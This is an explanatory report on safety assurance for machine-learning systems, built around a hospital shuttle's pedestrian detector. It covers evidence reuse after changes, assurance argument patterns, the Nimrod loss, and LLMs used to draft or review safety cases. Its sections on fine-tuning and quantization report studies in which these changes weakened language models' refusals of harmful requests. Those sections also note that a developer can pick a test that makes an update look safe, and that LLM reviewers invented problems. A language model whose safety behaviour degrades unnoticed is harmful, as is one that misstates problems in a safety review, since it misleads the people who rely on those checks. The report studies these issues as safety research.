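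False alarms can easily outnumber useful interventions because the guard checks constantly. At ten checks a second for ten hours, it makes 360,000 checks a day. If one check in a million is a false alarm, the shuttle brakes needlessly about once every three days. If the shuttle encounters 60 pedestrians a day and its detector misses one in a thousand, the guard is needed only about once every 17 days. Yang and Wang saw no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, counting each run as one encounter, the shuttle would stop needlessly about twice a day.

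Littlewood and Rushby consider how much harm false alarms cause as well as how often they occur. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor rejected data showing that the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, because its designers considered this implausible. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as its designers intended, so a proof that its program was correct would not have helped.

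Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding layers. A nuclear plant has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system assured to the highest level. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer. A second learned system could do a similar job on the shuttle by treating every object as a possible hazard and slowing the shuttle early. It would need only modest assurance, because the emergency brake would still be there if it failed. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several simple guards, each suited to a particular setting, with an assured component to choose between them. The shuttle might use a short-range guard at the crowded main entrance and a longer-range one on the open road.

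The hospital should also record every intervention and check on the video whether a person was there. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of monitoring because it can reveal a false claim before anyone is hurt. If the brake saves somebody every three days instead of every 17, the detector is much worse than the assurance case assumes.

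## Whether evidence survives a change to the model, the data or the setting

After a year of service, the hospital has test results, records of about 22,000 encounters with pedestrians, and a log of every time the emergency brake activated. Now the supplier is offering a retrained detector, the hospital wants to extend the route to a new building, and winter is approaching. Engineers disagree about how much of the old evidence still applies after changes like these.

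The strictest approach is to discard all earlier evidence after any change. Proven-in-use arguments come close to this, since they rarely survive even a bug fix. But a supplier who has to start collecting evidence again after every repair has a reason to leave known faults unrepaired. At the other extreme, a developer who adds up the miles driven by successive versions of its software treats them all as evidence about the latest version. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* argues that assessors should keep as much of the old evidence as they can justify.

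### When an old result still stands

The simplest justification for reusing a test result is that nothing capable of altering it has changed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, work out what this requires for an AI pipeline, the series of programs that prepares data, trains a model and tests it. In their scheme, each test produces a signed record of its result, the system's intended use and a digest of every input the test is supposed to depend on. A digest is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone edits the file. Before a system is released, a program called a gate compares it with these records.

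They prove that reusing old records leads to the same release decision as rerunning every test if four conditions hold:

1. The declared inputs of each test include everything that can change its outcome.
2. Each of those inputs has a digest, or the team has an explicit rule for when two versions count as equivalent.
3. The same inputs always produce the same decision, or old and new tests apply the same statistical rule.
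4. The gate checks all the records itself and does not rely on the program that chose which tests to rerun.

If a repeatable test's declared inputs include everything that affects its result, and none of those inputs has changed, then running the test again would give the same result.

For the hospital, this standard is clear but harsh. The detector's image tests remain valid under a new campus speed limit, as long as they do not depend on speed. Retraining the detector changes its weights, so any result that depended on the old weights is no longer valid. The hospital then keeps its brake measurements, the chip's certificate and the checks on its image labels, but loses the evidence about how often the detector misses people.

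Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested three gates on nine kinds of misuse and error, such as borrowing evidence from another deployment or editing a failed result into a pass. A gate that relied on the scheduling program caught one. A gate that checked for signed, passing records under the current policy caught three, and the full gate caught eight. All three missed the ninth, a change to how a fairness test defined its groups of people. Nobody had listed that definition among the test's inputs.

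### A replay of 714 pipelines

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied how often developers leave inputs off the list in public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool. Developers tell DVC what each stage of their pipeline depends on, and DVC reruns a stage only when one of those things changes. The researchers replayed 38,083 commits (saved changes to a project) across 714 pipelines. For each commit, they compared what DVC would have rerun with what the code showed each stage actually used.

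| Rule for what to rerun | Stage runs carried out | Commits that reuse an outdated result | The same, counting changes to installed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stages whose declared inputs changed (DVC's rule) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| The same, plus all local code that a stage loads | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The same, plus installed software | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
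| DVC's rule, but everything after a change that nobody declared | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs, but it reused at least one outdated result in 3.3% of commits, affecting 31% of the pipelines. The stages that evaluate a model were affected most, which is worrying because their output is the evidence itself. Of their reused results, 4.9% were outdated, compared with 2.8% for training stages.

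A pipeline that the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois uses to estimate home values shows how this happens. Its evaluation stage calculates how uniform and fair the estimates are. In January 2024, someone corrected a line of the evaluation script that had been capping estimates at 1 when it should have stopped them from falling below 1. The office had not declared the script as an input, so DVC would have kept the old fairness figures. The replay found outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits before the office declared its scripts, and in none of the next 141.

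A program can trace which local code files each stage loads and add them to the declared inputs. This reduced the share of commits with outdated results from 3.3% to 0.4%, and the pipelines still avoided 81.6% of stage runs. Rerunning a random sample of reused stages works less well. If a team reruns a fraction ρ of them each time, a missing input that matters in n releases goes undetected with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. At 10%, it takes 22 releases to bring that probability below one in ten. In the replay, a team that sampled 10% and declared each missing input it found would have avoided at most 22% of the affected commits, because developers kept adding new files.

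An outdated result can still be correct. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 of the flagged commits by hand and confirmed a missing input in 36, but only 14 of the changes could plausibly have altered the output. This suggests that about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that was probably out of date in substance. They also tried to run 40 flagged stages before and after the change. Only three gave repeatable results, and the output of one had changed. Most of the others failed because of missing files or packages, or errors in the code.

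The 3.3% describes public DVC projects, many of which are coursework or hobbies, and is not an estimate for makers of safety-critical systems. Most commits in these projects are not releases, and more than half of the pipelines never reused an outdated result. Companies may declare their inputs more carefully or less carefully than these projects do. The tracing also misses files that a program finds while running, so the true rate in these projects could be higher. The study shows more firmly that even a gate that checks every listed input cannot detect that the list is incomplete.

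### From winter to summer

After a relevant change, an old result no longer applies as it stands, but it may still provide some evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* considers a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without a failure and will now drive through the summer in the same city. The software stays the same, but the mix of rain, darkness, glare and traffic changes. An assessor may have good reason to think summer is no more dangerous than winter, without being sure.

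The method extends conservative Bayesian inference from one unknown failure probability to two. Let X_A be the chance of failure in a winter scenario and X_B the chance in a summer one. The assessor states three beliefs:

- P(X_A ≤ ε) = θ. In the example, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000.
- P(X_B ≤ ε) = θ. The assessor is equally confident of the same figure for summer.
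- P(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter.

The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After n_A winter scenarios and n_B summer scenarios without a failure, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior weight of each pair (X_A, X_B) by (1 − X_A)ⁿᴬ(1 − X_B)ⁿᴮ. As in the simpler version, the assessor then uses the worst prior that fits the stated beliefs.

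With 200 summer scenarios, the published confidence is 84.4% without any winter driving and about 89.9% after 1,000 winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

Both the modest exchange rate and the levelling off make sense once the assessor's doubts are written out. Here is one prior that fits the three beliefs, with the weight left on each possibility after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure:

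| Possibility | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Both seasons: one failure in 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.621 |
| Summer: one in 10,000; winter: one in 100 | 0.10 | Almost 0 |
| Both seasons: just over one in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Winter: no failures ever; summer: just over one in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.082 |

The claim is true in the first two rows. In the last row, the car is perfect in winter and too dangerous in summer. Only summer driving can provide evidence against this possibility, no matter how long the car is driven in winter.

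This table also casts doubt on the published figures. It gives a confidence of 84.7% (0.621 divided by the total of 0.733), which is below the published figure, although the method is supposed to report the lowest value that the beliefs allow. With no winter driving, the simpler formula for one failure probability gives 82.7%, also below the published 84.4%. The paper omits its proof, so its calculation may use a further assumption. The rough exchange rate still holds, since by this arithmetic 1,000 winter scenarios are worth at most about 160 summer ones.

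The 90% confidence in summer also needs support. In the example, it is based on the share of difficult scenarios falling from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. But having fewer difficult scenarios makes summer safer only if those scenarios are not also harder. Suppose the car fails in 0.5% of difficult winter scenarios and 0.01% of easy ones, or about 0.08% overall. If low sun is harder for its cameras than rain, and it fails in 1% of difficult summer scenarios and still 0.01% of easy ones, its overall failure rate is higher in summer, at about 0.10%.

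### What could justify the claim after retraining

The same mathematics could in principle apply evidence about an old detector to a retrained one, with X_A and X_B as the failure probabilities of the two versions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* leaves changes to the system for future work. The hard part would be justifying φ, because weather statistics don't show how retraining changed the network.

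The best source of evidence is probably a direct comparison of the old and new detectors. The hospital's old test results no longer apply once the weights change, but both detectors can process the same recordings overnight. If the new detector finds everyone that the old one found in all 22,000 encounters, then by the failure-free test rule the hospital can be 95% confident that retraining has introduced a new miss in no more than about one encounter in 7,300. This works only if the supplier has not trained the new detector on those recordings, which suppliers will often want to do because the recordings show the campus.

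An overall comparison can also hide harm to a small group. In the earlier example, the detector misses 0.02% of people walking in daylight, 0.2% of people walking at dusk and 5% of wheelchair users at dusk, or 6.2 people in 10,000 overall. Suppose retraining halves the first two rates but raises the third to 8%. The new detector is no worse overall, missing about 5.9 people in 10,000, but it misses more wheelchair users. A hospital should therefore make a no-worse-than claim for each group that matters, which requires far more recordings of the rare groups.

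### Whether fine-tuning undoes tested behaviour

Researchers have studied the effects of retraining most directly in language models. Developers often fine-tune a general-purpose model, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Even if the original model passed tests of whether it refuses harmful requests, the fine-tuned version might not pass them.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets with the safety-related questions removed. They tested 150 versions saved during training on 440 unsafe requests. In every combination of model and dataset, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests that the model fulfilled. The size of the increase depended partly on chance. When two versions of one model were trained on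 the same data with the same settings but a different random starting number, one could fulfil 73% of the requests and the other 82%. A test of one version is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the supplier used the same data and settings for both.

They also had one of the models write its own answers to the training questions and then fine-tuned it on those answers. Its refusals weakened much less, which suggests that most of the damage came from the new material and not from fine-tuning itself.

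Later work by the same group found less uniform results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and checked whether each had also learned its new task. By the end of training, the smallest model gave more harmful answers on average, the two largest were about as safe as before, and the fourth had become safer.

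Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous information, and an automated judge marked many of these letters as unsafe. The choice of test questions and judge could change the conclusion about the same model. A developer who wants to show that an update did no harm can therefore easily, even unintentionally, pick a test that supports that conclusion.

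Medical models are more relevant to the hospital. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two medical models with the general models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller pair and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety declined in three families of medical models but consistently improved in a fourth, so medical training does not always weaken refusals.

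Developers may not notice the damage, because the model can otherwise seem fine. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmful behaviour often returned after harmless fine-tuning, while output quality held steady or improved. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as a kind of forgetting and tries to prevent it with methods meant to let models learn new tasks without losing old ones. These methods may reduce the damage, but developers would still have to test the fine-tuned model.

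### Whether compression undoes it

Compression seems a milder change than fine-tuning because it isn't meant to teach the model anything. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The supplier of a shuttle's detector might quantize it for this reason.

*Q-resafe* (2025) reported that every compression technique it tested weakened safety. Later studies disagree on whether compression weakens or strengthens safety, but they agree that developers need to check. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 compressed versions of six models with the least compressed available version of each model. In ten cases, a standard measure of answer quality stayed about the same or rose while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. A developer who tested safety only when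 quality dropped would have released these ten versions without a safety test.

Kaya (2026) found that compressing a chat model to 4 bits can change its safety behaviour in either direction (*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*). One small model complied with 45.0% of a set of manipulative requests before compression and 34.8% afterwards, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. A second model was no easier to manipulate with these requests after compression. But when Kaya supplied the opening words of a harmful reply, the compressed version continued it in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

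Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Compression rounds each weight up or down a little. When Kaya shuffled these rounding errors among the weights, the effects averaged out to almost nothing. When Kaya reversed every error, the estimated effect on refusals also reversed. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of errors, which an assessor cannot judge from the number of bits. A popular 4-bit format changed neither of the two affected models. Kadadekar also found only small changes in refusals with this format, although it did not pass every check.

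Individual answers are also a poor guide to whether evidence survives a change. An 8-bit copy almost identical to the original changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of replies, some for the better and some for the worse, but did not significantly change the overall rate. Assessors should therefore compare overall rates on the same set of requests, and check whether the difference is larger than a trivial change would produce.

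Most of these models are small, and refusing a request is a different skill from detecting a pedestrian. Refusal also depends heavily on the first few words of a reply, which may make it unusually fragile. The sizes of these effects therefore do not carry over to the shuttle. The experiments refute the general assumption that an update preserves any behaviour nobody meant to change. They are equally strong evidence against assuming that every update makes a model less safe.

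### What regulators ask for

Requiring a full new assessment after every update would discourage useful updates. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans, and it issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, a company whose software detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it finds at least as many bleeds as the old one on a fixed test set. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

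Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in service, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications.

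Both rules move the judgement from the updated model to the plan for updating it. This prevents a manufacturer from choosing a favourable test after seeing the results, but it also locks in any weakness in the test. If the plan for the brain-scan software checks only the total number of bleeds found, an update that finds more large bleeds but misses more small ones can pass. Neither rule sets a figure for how much confidence old evidence should add to new.

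### Finding what a change affects

An assurance case records which claims depend on which evidence, so it can help engineers retest only what they need to. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, define a formal analysis that marks the parts of a case that a change may have put out of date. They built it into a tool and tried it on a family of medical devices. The analysis can cover the reasoning as well as the evidence. If the shuttle's case argues separately about open roads and covered walkways, and the new route goes through an underground car park, the results for roads and walkways still hold, but the argument no longer covers every place the shuttle goes.

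*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after each change. Engineers would then replace the evidence for invalid and uncertain claims, giving priority to those that matter most for safety and taking account of the cost. The researchers have so far implemented only the part that operates before a system enters service, using a robot that inspects nuclear stores as the example.

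A case can only guide this work if its links are complete, and the DVC study suggests that people often forget some. An engineer can often see which functions a change to conventional code might affect, but retraining can alter every weight in a network. So after retraining, every claim about the detector's behaviour belongs in the uncertain group unless there is evidence to the contrary.

### Noticing that an assumption has lapsed

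The setting can change even when the software does not. If a hospital on a self-driving vehicle's route opens a rehabilitation clinic, more wheelchair users will cross the road. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the corresponding claim is in doubt, even if no one has been hurt.

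*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, lists what engineers should settle for each condition they monitor:

- the assumption it concerns
- the signal they will measure, and how often
- the threshold at which the assumption no longer holds
- the response, and how quickly it must follow
- who has the authority to confirm or resolve the problem.

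The survey also recommends watching for gradual decline, such as more frequent interventions by a safety system.

The hospital is much more likely to notice a rise in wheelchair users at dusk if it counts them than if it counts the detector's misses. The shuttle meets about 1,800 pedestrians a month. In the earlier example, nine of them are wheelchair users at dusk, and if that number triples, the detector's overall miss rate rises above one in a thousand. The expected number of misses rises only from 1.1 to 2.0 a month, so an alarm set at five or more misses would go off in about 5% of months after the change. An alarm set at 18 or more wheelchair users at dusk would go off in 97% of months. If the counts vary by chance in the usual way for independent events, each alarm would go off falsely in fewer than 1% of months before the change.

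Monitoring the conditions a claim depends on can therefore give a much earlier warning than counting failures. But the hospital has to know which conditions matter, and staff would have to check a sample of the video, because the detector can't be relied on to count the people it tends to miss. The hospital should also keep counting misses, because they can reveal a problem that nobody thought to monitor.

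### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement is partly about how often a new version that developers believe to be no worse really is no worse, which they could measure. Before each update, a developer could write down its confidence in that claim, then test both versions on the same new encounters and record whether it was right. Two years of monthly updates would usually be enough to tell whether claims made with 90% confidence come true nine times in ten or only six. If nine in ten come true, assessors would have a basis for φ, at least for that developer and that kind of update. If only six do, they should give the old record much less weight.

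This would be expensive, since it may take tens of thousands of encounters to tell which of two good detectors misses fewer people. Only a company with a large fleet could do it for rare failures, and it would have to publish the results of its unsuccessful updates as well as its successful ones.

A quick check that reliably predicted harm would also change the argument, because a team could keep old evidence whenever an update passed. But Kadadekar found that neither the quality of a compressed model's answers nor four measurements of its internal workings reliably identified the dangerous versions. A score based on changes in how the model words its refusals flagged all ten dangerous versions, though Kadadekar had tuned it on the same models. It still needs to be tested on models that weren't used to design it.

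## Whether a completed argument pattern makes its conclusion follow

Suppose the hospital's engineers have filled in every slot of an argument pattern for the pedestrian detector, and every claim in it has some support. A reviewer still has to check whether the top claim must be true if all the claims below it are true. In patterns for learned components, the most doubtful step is the one from a test score to a claim about safety in service.

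### From a test score to a safety claim

Without its boxes and arrows, the argument for the shuttle's detector is short:

- Premise: the detector found the pedestrian in all 3,000 test recordings, which its developers had never seen.
- Conclusion: on the campus, the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand encounters.

The premise could be true and the conclusion false, for example if the team made every recording in summer daylight. By the failure-free test rule, 3,000 clean tests are enough for 95% confidence in the conclusion, but only if the engineers can add these premises:

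1. "Found" means what the shuttle needs it to mean, which is a report while the person is still at least 10 metres away.
2. The people who labelled the recordings marked every pedestrian.
3. The recordings cover every kind of encounter that happens on the campus, apart from kinds too rare to matter.
4. Each kind makes up about the same share of the recordings as of encounters in service.
5. The recordings show 3,000 separate encounters, not a few encounters filmed many times.
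6. The detector installed in the shuttle behaves like the one the team tested.
7. Nothing relevant changes after the test, or somebody notices the change and stops relying on the result.

"Too rare to matter" and "about the same share" also need numbers. AMLAS includes claims corresponding to most of these premises, but its main data claim is that the data are "sufficient". A team can agree to that without deciding how much mismatch the safety claim allows.

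The first premise is easy to overlook because developers often score detectors on single images. Suppose the test contains 1,000 encounters with 20 images each, and the detector finds the person in 99% of the 20,000 images. If the 200 misses are spread across 200 encounters, one image in each, they would do little harm because the detector finds the person in the next image. But if the misses are all 20 images in each of ten encounters, the detector would still score 99% while missing ten people in a thousand, ten times what the hospital allows.

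### The assurance gap

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, express the problem mathematically. In simplified form, the detector's actual failure rate is

Σ p(i) f(i),

where the sum covers every situation i that can occur in service, p(i) is how often it occurs, and f(i) is 1 if the detector breaks its safety requirement there and 0 if it does not. The team can only calculate an estimate from n test samples,

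(1/n) Σ g(j),

where g(j) is 1 if the detector fails whatever the team chose to measure on sample j. The estimate covers only some situations, gives them all equal weight, and may count the wrong thing as a failure. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the two rates the assurance gap.

Burton and Herd grade the doubts behind this gap on four levels, using a scheme by the economist Sheila Dow. Level 1 is chance in the world itself, and level 2 is statistical uncertainty, such as the width of a confidence interval. Level 3 is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and level 4 is doubt about whether anyone understands the situation well enough to say what could happen. Another 3,000 summer recordings would narrow the confidence interval, but they would not show whether summer recordings are the right ones. Burton and Herd find the gap particularly sensitive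 to doubts at levels 3 and 4.

They apply the scheme to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. One of its worst problems is at level 4, where nobody can show that the test conditions are complete without a full definition of a pedestrian. They suggest three remedies: simplifying the requirement so that the system detects every obstacle, human or not; restricting where it operates; and continuing to collect observations in service. The hospital's laser rangefinder already uses the first remedy. The first two change the system or its use, and rewording the argument could not replace them.

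### Making each step deductive

A step in an argument is deductive if the lower claims guarantee the claim above them, and inductive if they only make it more likely. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Their method turns each missing premise into a side-claim, an extra claim that needs its own evidence. For the shuttle, the seven premises above would become side-claims, along with an eighth, that the test could not mislead in any other way. If the team can't yet support the eighth, it can leave a side-claim in the diagram that amounts to "something missing here", to mark the step as incomplete.

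Bloomfield and Rushby show how this improves a claim about statistical testing. Their imaginary analyst starts with the claim "passed N tests" and asks whether an unreliable system could do the same. It could, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures in between. The analyst therefore claims instead that the system handled N successive demands without a failure and had no other failures.

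The same question helps a team judge how much a piece of evidence is worth. Let e be the evidence and c the claim. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The measure is near 1 when the evidence would be very unlikely if the claim were false, and near 0 when the evidence would be about equally likely whether the claim were true or false. Suppose a detector that meets the hospital's claim has a 90% chance of passing the test on summer recordings, and a detector that fails the claim because it misses people at dusk has an 85% chance. The measure is then about 0.03. If the recordings include enough dusk encounters to reduce the bad detector's chance to 5%, the measure rises to about 0.89. Bloomfield and Rushby usually advise teams to judge these probabilities as low, medium or high,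 because most of the benefit comes from considering them.

They also want teams to record defeaters and how they answered them. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video of the detector missing a man with an umbrella. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as learning that the supplier trained the detector on the test recordings. A second team can also build a countercase, an argument that the shuttle is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief in the top claim justified when the team has dealt with every doubt it identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

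Under this method, reusable reasoning should rest on a written theory that has been reviewed separately. A theory of sound testing, for example, would list what can go wrong in a test campaign and explain why the list is complete, and other projects could then reuse it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote Adelard's templates, contrast a template for a will, where lawyers have done the thinking and the user fills in names, with a template that handles routine matters and leaves the hard thinking to the user. They chose to support the user's own reasoning because autonomous systems are too new for a form that only needs filling in.

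### Whether induction can be avoided

Burton and Herd take the opposing view that safety assurance for these systems, like most safety assurance, has to be inductive. They use a method by Hawkins and others that leaves inductive steps in the safety argument and adds a separate confidence argument. For each piece of context, evidence or inference that the safety argument relies on, the confidence argument gives the reasons for believing it, the remaining uncertainties, and the reasons for thinking these are too small to cause concern.

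Their view has some support in logic. Anyone can make a step deductive by adding the side-claim "if the detector passes these tests, it is safe". The conclusion then follows, but the side-claim contains all the original doubt. Even a more useful side-claim, such as "the recordings cover every kind of encounter", needs inductive evidence, because the team can know the campus only from past experience. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the premises of an assurance case are plausible rather than certain, and allow inductive steps when there is no alternative.

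The two sides therefore disagree more about where to write doubt down than about how much of it exists. The choice could still matter, because a reviewer can check "Wheelchair users at dusk make up the same share of the recordings as of campus encounters" but cannot check "The tests support the claim". However, a good confidence argument could list the same doubt about wheelchair users, and neither paper tests which layout helps reviewers find more errors.

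### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

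The government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers. In extracts published in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In effect, people already believed an informal proven-in-use argument, so they treated the written case as paperwork.

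The Nimrod findings show that a safety case can miss a fatal hazard even after years of work and with an independent adviser. They do not show that a notation or a pattern caused the errors, and the aircraft had no learned components. Patterns may be especially open to this kind of misuse, because someone who already believes the system is safe can fill in the slots without thinking much.

Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, and he particularly welcomed its decision to introduce a new approach to safety cases. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes a similar view from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". In a speech, Haddon-Cave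 (2017) said that building a safety case can be tedious or rewarding, depending on attitude. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but reviewers see only the finished document, not the attitude of the people who wrote it.

### Fallacies and confirmation bias

Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* and found that fallacies were common enough to be significant and followed recurring themes. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate for the industry, and a fallacy in the argument does not prove that the system is unsafe. If the hospital's engineers inferred year-round safety from summer recordings, their original argument would contain a fallacy that Bloomfield and Rushby mention, reasoning from the specific to the general.

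Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects more broadly that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous results in its favour. She would rather engineers looked for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. A standard pattern could make this bias worse, because its top claim is that the system is safe and every empty slot below it is meant for supporting evidence.

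Bloomfield and Rushby agree that confirmation bias is a natural concern. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that reviewers usually arrive late in a project. Their own methods are meant to guard against bias at every step, by making the team ask what the evidence would look like if the claim were false and search for defeaters from the start. They report some success in training engineers and managers to use these ideas, which is encouraging but does not show that the resulting decisions are better.

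Teams can also search for defeaters superficially. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, such as easy objections that a team lists and answers so that the case appears to have survived serious criticism. The paper recommends recording why the team raised each defeater, its possible impact, and, if the team dismisses it, why. A reviewer can then check the reasons for dismissing the serious ones.

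### Language models as authors and critics

An assurance case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). Because cases can be this long, researchers have tried using language models to write parts of them, translate them into formal logic, look for defeaters and review the result.

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) is a review of 14 works, written for NASA. Only eight of the works described a study of how well the method worked. In some of these studies, researchers quizzed a model about the notation, although the answers are in online manuals. In others, they checked whether a model could reproduce parts of existing arguments, which might have been in its training data. In one such study, a model fully identified more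 than half of the known defeaters in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman conclude that no study had yet shown that the methods work for full safety arguments.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) report in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* that a 2025 comparison by Odu and others found machine-written cases "relatively good", but not good enough to certify critical systems without human intervention. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) had Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form. It changed or lost the meaning of 36 (about 13%). For example, it reduced "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities". If errors at that rate were independent, a case with 20 claims would have about a 7% chance of keeping every meaning intact. Translating the logic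 back into English exposed many of the losses, but it could miss an error if the return translation was faithful to a wrong formula.

Viger (2025) argues in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* that using a model to look for defeaters can do less direct harm, because an invented objection creates false doubt rather than false confidence. His team had a model generate 171 defeaters for two cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. About 52% were specific about what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% were hallucinations beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their assurance cases. People and the model each found some defeaters that the other missed.

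Another risk besides false doubt is that a long list of plausible objections can make a team think it has found all the important ones. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to claims from an engineering project. The models found the general class that contained the defeater he considered most important, but not the defeater itself. He also warns that the lists can swamp a team and replace its own thinking.

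Bloomfield tried to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed, with a method that biologists use to count fish. They tag the fish in one catch, then see how many of them turn up in a second. The models listed about 40 defeaters between them, and he estimated a total of about 70, but he does not consider the figure meaningful. The method assumes that the catches are independent, but models with similar training tend to find the same defeaters, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

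It is also hard to measure how good a defeater is. Rohlinger and colleagues compared two safety experts' ratings of Viger's defeaters using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the two systems and the three parts of each defeater, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The experts agreed on 42 of 75 ratings for why the cruise-control defeaters mattered, about as many as chance would produce given how often each expert used each rating.

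Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to rate defeaters, using examples on which the experts agreed. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means it always matched the human labels. The program may rate more consistently than people, but it learned from the same two experts' ratings, so its score does not show that the defeaters it rates highly expose real flaws.

Yu and colleagues tested four models as reviewers of whole cases. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the reviews. Newer models may well make fewer of all these errors. But supervising a model is a different job from writing or reviewing an argument unaided, and Graydon and Lehman say that nobody knows how well people supervise models.

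### When a filled-in pattern supports its conclusion

The hospital can rely on a completed pattern for its detector if the following conditions hold:

- The shuttle and its detector meet the pattern's conditions of use.
- For each step, the engineers have written down what else must be true for the conclusion to follow. They have evidence for each of these premises, or the decision maker has knowingly accepted the doubt.
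- The evidence would probably have looked different if the claim were false.
- Somebody who does not benefit from approval has looked for defeaters, and can see why the team dismissed each one.
- If a serious defeater turns up, the hospital is willing to change the shuttle, restrict its route or cancel the service.

Even then, the conclusion should be no stronger than the premises allow. If the team has no recordings of snow, it can claim that the detector works in the conditions it tested and keep the shuttle off the road when it snows.

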